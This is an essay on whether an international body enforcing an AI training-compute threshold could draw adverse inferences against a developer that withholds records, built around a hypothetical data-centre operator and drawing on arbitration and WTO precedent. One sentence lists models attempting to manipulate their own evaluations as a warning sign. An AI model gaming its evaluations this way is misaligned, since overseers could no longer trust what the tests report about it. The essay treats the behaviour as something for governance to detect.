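# Adverse inferences against AI developers who withhold proprietary evidence

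## What an international finding about AI training would need from developers

An adverse inference is a conclusion that evidence a party withheld would have counted against that party. Courts, arbitrators and trade panels sometimes draw one when a party clearly has a document but won't produce it and gives no good reason. The same problem would arise under an international agreement to stop or slow the training of advanced AI at a threshold, meaning an agreed level of computing power or model capability. An international body would have to make a trigger finding, which is a formal decision that a developer had crossed the threshold. Much of the best evidence would be on the developer's own computers, and much of that would be commercially confidential. If the developer refused to hand it over, the body would have to decide whether to treat the refusal as evidence that training had crossed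 the threshold.

As of December 2026, no international body exists to make findings about AI training, so nobody has had to decide whether to draw adverse inferences against developers who withhold proprietary evidence. Any answer has to rely on law and practice in other fields, and a hypothetical case helps to check the reasoning.

### An imagined case

Suppose a company called Calder owns a data centre with 2,000 AI chips, each about as powerful as an Nvidia H100. Its host state has joined an agreement that bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Calder has declared that the chips only run existing models for paying customers. Then electricity records show the site drawing nearly full power for twenty days, and a supplier's former employee reports unusually fast cabling between the chips, which training needs far more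 than running existing models does. The body overseeing the agreement asks the host state for Calder's job records for those twenty days. The host state passes the request to Calder, which refuses, saying the records would reveal its engineering methods to rivals. The host state does not compel Calder to provide them.

The threshold here comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and the paper's estimates imply that each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, Calder's chips performed about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in twenty days. If all of those operations went into a single training run, Calder used more than three times the threshold. If the longest run took less than about six days, and smaller runs or bulk jobs for customers filled the remaining time, Calder stayed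 under it. The electricity records are consistent with both possibilities, but checking the job records would probably settle the question in an afternoon.

### Thresholds and the evidence for them

Calder's agreement uses a compute threshold, a limit on the operations that go into training. A capability threshold would limit what the finished model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without people. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants superintelligence halted, and they would have preferred to limit capabilities. The institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why they chose compute. Nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, which may be too late, but a developer can estimate compute before a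 run begins and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips.

The price is a loose fit. Better data and better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same number of operations, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model needs. Even the counting rules remain unsettled. It is no surprise, then, that proposals differ widely. In a review of them, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. (The European Union's AI Act already attaches a legal presumption to the top figure.)

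Capability thresholds depend on evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, and these are unreliable. Rewording a test question can change the score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help a non-expert build a weapon. Members of a body that had every test result could still disagree about what the results meant, which makes it harder to say what a missing result would have proved.

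The main kinds of evidence are these.

| Evidence | What it could help settle | Who holds it | Why developers guard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs and code | How many operations a run used, and by what method | The developer | Rivals could copy the method |
| Chip-use records | Which chips worked, when and how hard | The data-centre operator or cloud provider, which may also be the developer | They can expose customers' data or military work |
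| Evaluation results | What the model can do | The developer, and sometimes a government institute or private tester | They show rivals and attackers where the model is weak |
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | What the model can do when outsiders test it themselves; their quantity also hints at the compute used | The developer | Whoever copies the weights has the product, and can strip out its safety filters |

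A body could get some of this without the developer. If Calder had rented its chips, the cloud provider could have reported how much computing Calder used. Scholefield and colleagues want governments to require such reports. Customs data, satellite images and energy monitoring can reveal a large data centre from outside. But this evidence mostly sets an upper limit on what a developer could have trained. To learn what the chips did, the body needs records or access, and Calder controls both.

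Access to evidence about a model's capabilities is even more uneven. The most thorough evaluations require access to the model's inner workings, and some developers claim they can get better performance from their own models than outsiders can. If so, a body that tests a model without the developer's help may underestimate what it can do.

A developer may guard its records for reasons other than hiding a violation. Training data can contain health records and banking data as well as trade secrets, and the theft of model weights endangers the public as well as harming the company. When such reasons should excuse a refusal is a separate question.

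### Who has to prove what

Three terms from the law of evidence matter for everything that follows.

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if a fact is not proved. If the body bears it, Calder wins when the evidence leaves the question open, so refusing to hand over evidence may be Calder's best move unless the body can hold the refusal against the company. If Calder must instead prove that it stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, refusing is self-defeating, and the body hardly needs an adverse inference.

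The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as proved. Many civil courts require only that the fact be more likely than not, while criminal courts require much greater certainty. An AI agreement could reasonably set a lower standard for extra monitoring than for sanctions.

A *prima facie case* is evidence strong enough to win if the other side does not answer it. Whether the body has one against Calder is debatable. The power records and the tip about the cabling show that the chips were heavily used and the site was suitable for training, but not that any single run exceeded the limit.

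Writers on AI policy already disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, though seldom in these terms. Scholefield and colleagues read Righetti's proposal as assuming that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries must, but accept that nobody can yet supply it in full.

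### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The incident channel lets one government ask the other what happened in a data centre, but it does not entitle anyone to the logs.

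Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement also concerns the use of AI rather than its training. A stronger agreement looks unlikely for now, since Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same week.

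Some of the pressure for limits comes from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments that he and the leaders of OpenAI and other companies made that month. Amodei wants action inside companies, between companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China. One element is independent evaluators embedded in the companies, according to Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026).

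An embedded evaluator might have prevented the dispute over Calder by seeing the job records before anyone had a reason to ask for them. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, objects that evaluators solve the problem only within the company where they work. Beijing would still have to believe what an evaluator in an American laboratory reported, and Washington would have to believe an evaluator in a Chinese one. No current proposal gives a shared institution the power to make a trigger finding that both governments would accept.

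### What the proposals ask for

Under Wagman's own plan, the two governments would agree on warning signs in advance, and would slow or pause specified work when the signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Possible signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in chip use. The plan would let governments act before a dangerous model exists. It would also make the body more dependent on developers, because apart from jumps in chip use, mostly only a company's own staff can see these signs.

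Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty built around a compute threshold. Crossing the threshold would be allowed, but it would trigger audits of the model by government AI safety institutes with access to its inner workings, along with checks on the developer's security and management. States would have to pause development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The text supports two readings of the burden of proof, and the treaty's drafters would need to choose between them. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a developer who withholds access would fail the audit. But the duty to pause arises only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, so a developer who withholds access might be able to continue.

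The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is the most detailed of the three and by far the strictest. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of older models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance reporting and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The 10²² threshold would change Calder's position considerably, because two thousand chips reach it in under an hour and a half. The accusers would only have to prove one short unreported run, though they would still have to show that it was training.

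A state that suspected Calder would first notify the host state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. If that did not resolve the concern, the accusing state could ask an Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at another state's request. The host state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Council called for an inspection. But the Council must approve inspections by consensus, so either founding member could block a visit to its own territory. *Article X*, a variant of the same text from If Anyone Builds It, requires only a majority.

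The draft requires officials to protect commercial and industrial secrets, allows inspectors to pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, and bars anyone from carrying storage devices or data out of a training facility. But Article X also obliges the coalition's technical body to give everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. American and Chinese developers would therefore have to assume that whatever they showed the technical body could reach the other country's government, and I think it would be reasonable for them to hesitate.

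What happens if the developer hesitates for good? Articles X to XII cover inspections, disputes and the use of force, and they contain no rule on what a refusal proves. Nor does the rest of the draft. Three provisions come near:

- Under Article IV, the technical body may deny permission for a run if it does not get sufficient access to the data. That works for a run still to come, and Calder's is over.
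- Under Article VII, operators must switch chips off when the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. This would stop Calder's next run without establishing whether the last one produced a forbidden model.
- Under Article II, all parties assume that development which is unauthorised *and* in breach of the training limits aims at superintelligence. The assumption supplies a motive once somebody has proved the breach. It does not help to prove the breach.

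The gap matters most under Article XII. A state may take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, when there is "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out or about to begin prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the Council reviews them. But the draft does not define credible evidence. One government could count Calder's refusal towards it while another saw ordinary commercial caution, and the draft provides no way to settle the disagreement before the first one acts.

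## The adverse inference in international arbitration

The draft AI agreements have no rule on what may be inferred from a refusal to hand over evidence, but international arbitration has a written one. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have it decided by a tribunal of one or more private judges. Companies arbitrate over cross-border contracts, and foreign investors arbitrate against states. A tribunal can order a party to hand over a document, but it cannot send police to search an office or jail a director for contempt. The body in the Calder case would probably have the same limits. The comparison is imperfect because both sides of an arbitration have consented to the tribunal, whereas Calder's host state joined the AI agreement and Calder did not.

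### What a tribunal infers

Van Houtte (2009), in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration*, treats an adverse inference as a conclusion about what the missing evidence contains. To decide the case, the tribunal must then infer from those contents whether the disputed fact is true.

Suppose the body concludes that Calder's job records would hurt Calder. They might show a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they might also show a customer under sanctions, or chips that Calder had sold to two customers at once, and neither of those would prove a breach of the agreement. Van Houtte gives the example of a debtor who withholds board minutes that supposedly acknowledge a debt. A tribunal can probably infer that the debtor admitted owing something, but it cannot infer how much or whether the admission came with conditions.

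That limit matters for a compute threshold because the threshold is an amount. Calder's refusal might support the claim that the chips were training a model, but it is little evidence of how many operations the longest run used. An arbitral tribunal of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) faced a similar problem when a party asked it to calculate damages from an adverse inference alone. The tribunal declined, calling the exercise speculative. In Calder's case, the power records and the chip count give only a ceiling on the number of operations, and the body would still have to show how Calder divided them between jobs.

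Tribunals use the inference in two ways, which *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitral Practice* (Greenberg and Lautenschlager, 2011) rather unhelpfully calls "improper" and "proper". An "improper" inference only adds weight to a case that is already complete. In one ICC dispute, a borrower denied that its signatory had authority to take out a loan, although there was evidence that the borrower had already made repayments. It then refused to produce the financial statements that should have recorded them. The tribunal inferred that the borrower had ratified the loan, but the lender's evidence could have proved this without the inference.

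A "proper" inference fills a gap in the evidence that would otherwise cause a party to lose. For example, a buyer received ten shipments of raw material, mixed the first six with other goods and sold them on. After customers complained, it tested the remaining four and found them far below standard. The seller's test reports showed that all ten were fine, but there were signs that the seller had conspired with the laboratory to forge them. The seller refused to produce the documents behind the reports, and the tribunal inferred that all ten shipments were substandard, although nobody could test the first six.

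An inference against Calder would also have to fill a gap in the evidence. But the buyer had four failed tests of the same product from the same seller, while the body has no proof that Calder ever carried out a forbidden run.

Lawyers disagree about whether a gap-filling inference moves the burden of proof. Van Houtte, following Jeremy Sharpe, thinks it moves only the burden of *producing* evidence. The respondent must produce some evidence, but the claimant still loses if the whole record does not persuade the tribunal. Greenberg and Lautenschlager reply that when the claimant could not have proved a particular fact and wins on it because the respondent stayed silent, the burden of proof has shifted for that fact, whatever the tribunal calls it. They seem right about the effect, so a body that fills gaps this way should admit that it is asking the developer to disprove an alleged fact.

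### From unpaid typewriters to the IBA Rules

An early statement of the idea comes from the case of William Parker, an American dealer in Mexico City who claimed that Mexican government departments owed him $39,090.05 for typewriters, supplies and repairs. The United States brought his claim before a commission that the two countries had set up by treaty. Mexico offered no evidence about the deliveries and argued that Parker had not proved his case.

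In *William A. Parker (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926), the Mexico/U.S.A. General Claims Commission said that a respondent had no right "merely to wait in silence" when it could reasonably be expected to speak. Mexico could find out far more easily than the United States which of the men who signed Parker's receipts had been officials. If a government had special knowledge of important evidence and did not produce it or explain why, the Commission could take that into account. One reason for this rule was that the Commission could not summon witnesses. However, it did not treat evidence as conclusive just because the other side left it unanswered.

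Mexico suggested that it might have lost many of its records in the disorder of those years. The Commission replied that Mexico could at least have stated whether the man who took the deliveries worked for it. By the same reasoning, Calder could state how long its longest job ran without disclosing its engineering methods.

The Commission was more cautious on another issue. Mexico argued, with poor proof, that Parker had transferred the claim to a Mexican company. The commissioners thought they might have been justified in deciding the point for Parker, but they asked both governments for better evidence because the truth "may be readily and definitely established". This precedent weakens the case for a quick inference against Calder, whose records could settle its case just as readily. However, the two governments had given the Commission poor answers rather than refusing outright.

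Cheng argues in *General Principles of Law as applied by International Courts and Tribunals* that the Commission in *Parker* used "burden of proof" in an unusual sense and did not abolish it in international cases, as some readers thought. The decision supports this reading, since it accepts that whoever alleges a fact must ordinarily bring evidence of it. Cheng also quotes the same Commission's 1929 decision in *Melczer Mining*, where it assumed only that the missing evidence would not have refuted the charge. Applied to Calder, this would mean assuming only that the records would not clear the company, and the body would still have to win on the evidence it already had. Modern arbitration rules let a tribunal go further and infer that the records would count against Calder.

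The best-known modern adverse-inference rule is in the International Bar Association (IBA) rules of evidence. The IBA included it in 1999 and kept it in the 2010 and 2020 revisions. The rules apply only when the parties agree to them or a tribunal adopts them, and many tribunals treat them as guidelines.

### Article 9(6) and 9(7)

The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020) cover adverse inferences about documents in Article 9(6) and about all other evidence, including testimony, in Article 9(7). These article numbers have changed with each revision, which makes older cases confusing to read.

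| Version | Documents | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 9(4) | 9(5) |
| 2010 | 9(5) | 9(6) |
| 2020 | 9(6) | 9(7) |

A tribunal can apply Article 9(6) only if the other party has formally requested the document or the tribunal has ordered its production. A request must identify a document or a narrow category of documents, and explain why it is relevant to the case and material to the outcome, and why the requesting party thinks the other side has it. A request for "all records about training" would probably fail, but one for "the job records for these 2,000 chips over these twenty days" should pass.

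A request alone can support an adverse inference only if the other party does not object in time. Calder has objected on grounds of commercial confidentiality, which the Rules permit if the tribunal finds the grounds compelling. A continued refusal can lead to an inference only if the tribunal rejects the objection and orders production. In the story so far, the body has only requested the evidence, so it could not yet draw an inference under the IBA Rules.

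Next, the party must fail to produce the document "without satisfactory explanation". Read literally, these words apply when a party fails to answer a request but not when it disobeys an order, perhaps because it should have given its reasons before the order came. Tribunals do not always read them that way, so a satisfactory explanation can defeat an inference even after an order. In the *Dongwoo* case, which reached the Singapore High Court in 2008, a tribunal had rejected a company's confidentiality objection and ordered it to produce technical documents. The company still refused. The tribunal eventually accepted its explanation and drew no inference, and the court let the award stand.

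If these conditions are met, the tribunal "may infer" that the document would be adverse to the party's interests, but it does not have to. The article permits an inference only about the document, not that the other side's whole allegation is true.

Article 9(7) applies the same test to other evidence, such as an engineer's testimony or, on a natural reading, access to a site. In such cases, a tribunal may have a better option than drawing an inference. When one party to an ICC arbitration refused to let the other inspect some machines, the tribunal ordered an inspection and set conditions for it. If the body could get an inspector into Calder's data centre on terms that protected Calder's methods, it might not need to draw an inference.

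### Sharpe's conditions and the Calder case

The IBA Rules give little guidance on when a tribunal should use its discretion. In 2006 Sharpe proposed five conditions drawn from the published awards of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments created in 1981 to settle claims arising from the Iranian revolution. Greenberg and Lautenschlager found the conditions broadly consistent with ICC practice. Jun (2023), in *Adverse Inferences as Sanctions in International Arbitration*, treats all five as necessary.

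Sharpe first requires the party seeking the inference to produce all the supporting evidence it can get. In three of the ICC cases, tribunals refused to infer anything from a missing witness because the party complaining had never tried to call the witness itself. The body would therefore need more evidence than Calder's electricity use. It should question the supplier's former employee and ask the supplier for its invoices. It could also ask Calder's customers how much computing they bought during the twenty days. If they bought only a tenth of what the chips could deliver, Calder would have to explain the gap. A government that accused Calder on the basis of secret intelligence might have to reveal that intelligence before it could seek an inference.

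Calder must also have access to the evidence. This is usually easy to show when a company admits that it has the records and refuses to share them, as Calder does. It would be harder if Calder said it had deleted them. One ICC tribunal drew an inference against a company that had lost its emails when it replaced its servers, although employees were ready to confirm the loss under oath. Another declined to draw an inference in either direction from a ship's logbook that had reportedly burned, partly because the logbook would have helped its owner too. An AI agreement could avoid most such arguments by specifying how long operators must keep job records.

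The inference must be reasonable, consistent with the other facts and logically related to what the missing evidence would probably contain. In *Riahi*, Iran failed to produce a company's share register, and the claimant asked the Iran–United States tribunal to infer that she owned 510 bearer shares. The tribunal refused, because Iranian law did not require companies to record transfers of bearer shares in the register. Job records are much more closely connected to the disputed fact, because they would show a long training run.

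But the body has to say precisely what it infers. To find Calder over the threshold, it would have to infer that one training run occupied all 2,000 chips for about six days or more. Van Houtte warns against choosing one inference when the evidence fits several, and the electricity records fit shorter runs or customer work just as well.

The body also needs prima facie evidence, a term tribunals use in two senses. One ICC arbitrator wanted evidence that would establish the fact if nobody contradicted it. The evidence against Calder probably falls short of that. When the inference fills a gap, Greenberg and Lautenschlager accept evidence that makes the allegation plausible but could not prove it. Their version explains the practice better, because a claimant who meets the stricter test against a silent opponent will win without any inference. But it also carries a greater risk of error, because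 the evidence against Calder would probably pass, and so would the same evidence against a company that had only been serving busy customers.

Finally, Calder must know, or have reason to know, that it is expected to produce evidence in its defence. Van Houtte would have the tribunal warn the party of the exact inference it is considering, so that the party can reconsider its refusal or answer with other evidence. If the tribunal threatens only to draw "appropriate" inferences, Calder cannot tell whether it is about to lose on one long run or on some other charge. Because the body sent its request to the host state, it would also have to make sure the warning reached Calder.

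In a 1996 ICC award, the arbitrators drew an adverse inference when the conditions for one were met. One company had received trade secrets from another under a confidentiality agreement and later developed a related product. The dispute depended on whether its experiments had begun before the secrets became public. The company refused to hand over its laboratory records, despite a formal request and a warning from the tribunal. The arbitrators wrote that they had no hesitation in inferring that the work had begun too early. Like the body in Calder's case, they wanted to know what a company had done in its own research facilities, and the best evidence was in the company's files. But their question was easier, because they only had to decide whether the work came before or after a date.

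### Dresser-Rand and the missing order

All of this assumes that the tribunal orders production, gives a warning and hears the reply. In the *Dresser-Rand* arbitration, the tribunal took none of these steps for the documents in question, but a court still upheld its award.

In 2011 the American company Dresser-Rand agreed to buy a Spanish company, Grupo Guascor, from a group of Spanish shareholders. The two sides disputed an adjustment to the price, and in 2012 twelve sellers began an ICC arbitration. They asked for reports that the bank UBS and the accounting firm KPMG had prepared before the sale. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Will Adverse Inferences Help Make Document Production in International Arbitration More Efficient?*, the buyers neither objected to the request nor produced the reports. The tribunal never ordered production or asked for an explanation. In finding partly for the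 sellers in February 2015, a majority of the arbitrators relied on what was then Article 9(5) to infer that the reports would have hurt the buyers.

The buyers asked the Paris Court of Appeal to annul the award, arguing that the tribunal had applied the IBA Rules without consulting them and had denied them a fair hearing. As Linklaters' *"Adverse inference" doctrine endorsed by the Paris Appeal Court* notes, they pointed out that neither the ICC's rules nor the document defining the tribunal's task mentioned the IBA Rules. They also complained that the sellers had never asked for an inference.

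The court rejected every argument on 28 February 2017. The tribunal's first procedural order had referred to the IBA Rules, and the court held that the parties had accepted them. The request for the reports was clear and precise, and the buyers had had a chance to object. The court therefore saw no need for an order or for a special invitation to comment.

Skipping the order was fair, on the whole. Van Houtte had considered the argument that a party has no duty to produce a document until the tribunal orders it to, but the Rules support the opposite view. Article 3(4) of the current version requires a party to produce every requested document in its possession to which it makes no objection. If a party's silence made an order necessary, the party could gain time by ignoring requests.

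The tribunal's failure to ask for an explanation is harder to defend. It had to decide whether the buyers had a satisfactory one, and a single letter asking them would have solved the problem. The buyers could have volunteered an explanation, but a company that receives a long list of document requests may not realise which unanswered item will later count against it, particularly if its opponent never mentions the point again.

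The omission probably did little harm in this case, because the inference played a small part. McCarthy Tétrault's *Paris Court of Appeal Potentially Increases Scope of the Doctrine* (2017) stresses that the court thought the majority had relied mainly on exhibits it had read, and warns against overstating the decision. The court did not have to decide whether a tribunal could fill a decisive gap in the same way. A trigger finding against Calder would require an inference that fills such a gap, and the finding could shut down the company's research. *Dresser-Rand* is weak authority for drawing that inference without a warning. The shortcut would not apply either, because Calder objected to the request.

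### How often tribunals draw the inference

Greenberg, a former deputy secretary general of the ICC's arbitration court, and Lautenschlager suspected that tribunals avoided adverse inferences. They examined 33 ICC awards from 2004 to 2010 in which a party had asked for one. Some awards involved more than one disputed fact, which made 36 instances in all. Tribunals drew an inference in 12 instances, and in seven of those it decided the outcome. In 20 instances the tribunal said it could reach its conclusion without one.

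These figures are less discouraging for claimants than they look. Jun cites the survey as evidence that arbitrators are reluctant to draw the inference, and reports that they refused it in nearly 60 per cent of cases because they did not need it. But a tribunal that already has enough evidence has little reason to speculate about a missing document. If the 12 and the 20 do not overlap, tribunals drew the inference in 12 of the remaining 16 instances. The sample is small, comes from one institution, and excludes every case in which a party thought the request not worth making.

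All 12 inferences followed a failure to obey an order to produce documents. Parties that asked for an inference mainly because of missing documents succeeded 11 times, and in ten of those cases the opponent had withheld one or more very specific documents. No tribunal established a fact solely because a witness had stayed away. A body that ordered Calder to produce twenty days of job records would therefore have a much stronger case for an inference, if Calder refused, than one that complained of general uncooperativeness.

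Arbitrators may also draw inferences that they do not state in their awards. *La deducción de inferencias negativas de la no producción de prueba* (2017) reports that judges and arbitrators rarely draw adverse inferences, while a commentary by the drafters of the 1999 IBA Rules described the practice as routine. Both could be accurate, because Van Houtte suggests that a party's obstruction may influence arbitrators who leave it out of their reasons to avoid giving the loser something to challenge in court. Studies of written awards cannot measure this influence. An international body should not draw unstated inferences, because a developer cannot respond to reasoning that it never sees.

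### Reasoning about facts or punishing bad faith

People disagree about how readily tribunals should draw the inference partly because they disagree about its purpose. Jun wants tribunals to use it as a sanction. Arbitrators have no police to enforce their orders, and an order to pay legal costs is a weak threat, because a party would rather win and pay the costs than hand over the document that makes it lose. The party that withholds evidence has also created the uncertainty, so it seems fair that it should bear the risk of a mistake. Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Inferences in Defense of Good Faith* adds that parties who agree to arbitrate promise to cooperate in gathering evidence, and that the inference enforces this promise. English law gives the use of the inference as a sanction some support, since the Arbitration Act lists adverse inferences among a tribunal's possible responses when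 a party disobeys certain orders.

Greenberg and Lautenschlager answer that an adverse inference is indirect evidence, which the tribunal has to weigh with everything else. Bad behaviour does not change what a document contains, so if Calder's records show only customer jobs, that remains true however rude Calder was to the body. The IBA Rules deal with bad faith separately, in Article 9(8), which lets a tribunal make the offending party pay costs. World Trade Organization adjudicators likewise deny that the inference is a penalty.

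The two views often recommend the same thing. A party that refuses in bad faith usually has something to hide, so its bad faith is itself evidence. Jun notes that since 2015 American federal courts have been able to impose the harshest sanctions for lost electronic evidence, including an instruction to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. That rule makes sense as a limit on punishment, and also as reasoning about what the evidence contained, since people seldom deliberately destroy evidence they think will help them. Greenberg and Lautenschlager also care as much about deterrence as Jun does, and want parties to worry that withholding a document could lose them the case.

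The two views lead to different results when a party has behaved badly but its behaviour reveals little about the facts. Suppose Calder carelessly deleted its job records months before anyone suspected it. A tribunal that wanted to punish Calder might still draw an adverse inference, to encourage other operators to keep their files. A tribunal concerned with the facts would infer nothing, because the deletion is about equally likely whether or not Calder had crossed the threshold. The punitive approach can go far. Under the Prague Rules, a 2018 alternative to the IBA Rules, if a party disobeys any instruction, the tribunal may, where appropriate, draw an adverse inference about the relevant issue or even the party's whole case. Jun favours sanctions but finds this too sweeping.

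For an AI agreement, the factual view is safer. Other governments would take a trigger finding to mean that a dangerous training run had taken place, and under Scher and colleagues' draft some might treat it as grounds for sabotage or a military strike. They would need to know whether the body believed that Calder had trained the model or was only punishing Calder for withholding its records.

When an adverse inference depends on the facts, an obstructive developer will sometimes escape it. *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* calls it unrealistic to rely on inferences as a systematic way to make parties produce evidence. States that want developers to hand over their records every time will have to penalize refusal separately.

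## How WTO panels treat governments that withhold commercial data

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is in some ways a better comparison for an AI agreement than commercial arbitration, because its rules come from treaties and its disputes are between governments. When one member accuses another of breaking the rules, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case. Until December 2019, the loser could appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body. The evidence is often commercial, such as the terms of a loan to an airline or an importer's application for a licence. Panels, like arbitrators, cannot seize documents, and several governments have refused to hand them over.

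### Canada's aircraft loan

In the late 1990s Brazil and Canada, which make competing regional jets, accused each other of subsidising exports. One of Brazil's targets was the Export Development Corporation (EDC), a Canadian state lender that helped airlines pay for Canadian planes. Under WTO rules, government financing is a subsidy only if it confers a "benefit", which roughly means better terms than the borrower could get on the market, so Brazil needed to know the EDC's terms.

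Brazil concentrated on one deal, with the American airline company ASA Holdings. Its only information about the deal came from a quarterly filing and an annual report that ASA had published. Brazil asked Canada for details during the consultations that come before a panel, and Canada refused. The panel then asked for the terms and conditions of the financing, and Canada refused again.

Canada defended its refusal by saying that Brazil had not yet made out a prima facie case. In *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body called a version of this argument "bereft of any textual or logical basis". A panel may need a document to decide whether the complainant has a prima facie case, and a government that refuses on this ground is deciding a question that belongs to the panel. Calder's host state could similarly argue that the electricity records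 and the tip about the cabling do not amount to a prima facie case. On the Appellate Body's reasoning, the weakness of that evidence might be a good reason not to infer anything from a refusal, but it would not excuse the refusal.

Canada also argued that the information was a business secret and that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate. This could have been the better excuse, but Canada had proposed the procedures itself, and the panel had adopted them with one change that Brazil wanted. The Appellate Body held that Canada could not ask for special procedures and then reject them unilaterally. The panel had the authority to set its own procedures, and Canada had not appealed its decision. Canada had also joined Brazil in asking the Appellate Body to use the same procedures for the appeal, a request that the judges found "curious".

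Because Canada's position was so awkward, the ruling offers limited guidance on how to treat a government that objects from the start to protection that really is too weak. But under the ruling, the panel decides what protection is adequate, rather than whoever holds the document.

### The duty to answer

The WTO's treaty on disputes provides that a member "should respond promptly and fully" when a panel requests information. Canada argued that this created no legal duty, but the Appellate Body held that it did. It reasoned that if members could refuse, the panel's right to seek information would be worthless, and any government could stop a case by withholding the facts. It added that members had promised to take part in disputes in good faith. An AI agreement could avoid this argument by using "shall" instead of "should".

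The treaty does not specify what a panel may conclude when a member breaks this duty. The Appellate Body reasoned that panels routinely infer one fact from others, and that a refusal to answer is another fact they can use. It noted that other international tribunals do the same, citing the *Parker* case about the unpaid typewriters and the *Corfu Channel* case at the International Court of Justice.

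The Appellate Body then distinguished the burden of proof, a procedural rule for managing a dispute fairly, from an inference, which is a step in reasoning about evidence. A panel may therefore draw an inference even if the complainant has not yet made out a prima facie case. That seems to conflict with Sharpe's conditions for arbitration, which include prima facie evidence. The two approaches differ less in practice, because the Appellate Body still required the facts to "rationally support" the inference, and a refusal alone will rarely do that.

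The Appellate Body denied that an adverse inference is a punishment, but it still cared about deterrence. It wrote that the dispute system depends to a large extent on panels' willingness to do everything they can to make parties answer. A panel should be willing to remind a party during the proceedings that a refusal may lead to inferences about how incriminating the missing information is. This is weaker than Van Houtte's advice to arbitrators, because the panel need not name the exact inference, and the Appellate Body did not say that a panel loses the power to draw inferences if it gives no reminder.

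All of this depends on the panel having asked for the information, and panels have some freedom not to. That freedom has limits. According to the WTO's index of rulings, the Appellate Body faulted a panel in a dispute over American support for large civil aircraft for refusing to request information that the European side needed to make its case. When deciding whether to ask, a panel should consider who has the information, whether there is another reasonable way to get it, and why the party has not produced it. In a dispute over plain packaging for tobacco, Australia first tried to get data from the private companies that had collected it. The panel asked Ukraine, whose expert reports relied on the data, only after that failed.

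But a panel must not make the complainant's case for it. In an earlier dispute over Japanese rules on testing imported produce, a panel ruled against Japan because the panel's own experts had suggested an alternative to the tests, though the United States had never argued for it. The Appellate Body reversed that finding. If the body overseeing the AI agreement had accused Calder only of a single run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same principle would stop it from using Calder's refusal to find the company guilty of a different violation.

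### Why Brazil still lost on the loan

The Appellate Body rejected both of Canada's excuses but still ruled against Brazil on the financing. The panel had seen no sufficient basis to infer a benefit, since Brazil had not tried to show that ASA borrowed on better terms than the market offered. The Appellate Body found the panel's explanation unclear and said that, had it been deciding the case itself, it "might well have concluded" that the missing information would have hurt Canada. But it could correct only legal errors and abuses of discretion, and it found neither, so the allegation remained unproven.

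Brazil relied on thin evidence, a former EDC president's boast that the lender's support gave Canadian exporters "an edge". Canada replied that the edge was expertise in putting together financial packages, and the panel accepted that the remark could be read either way.

On appeal, Brazil made a more promising argument. ASA's financing ran for 16.5 years, while an arrangement among members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, allowed governments to offer no more than ten. Canada responded by citing four other deals that it said showed terms of up to 18 years were commercially normal. The Appellate Body refused to consider the argument because Brazil had not made it to the panel and settling it would have required new facts. If Brazil had raised it in time, the panel would have had a specific reason to doubt the terms, and Canada's refusal might then have been enough for the panel to find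 in Brazil's favor.

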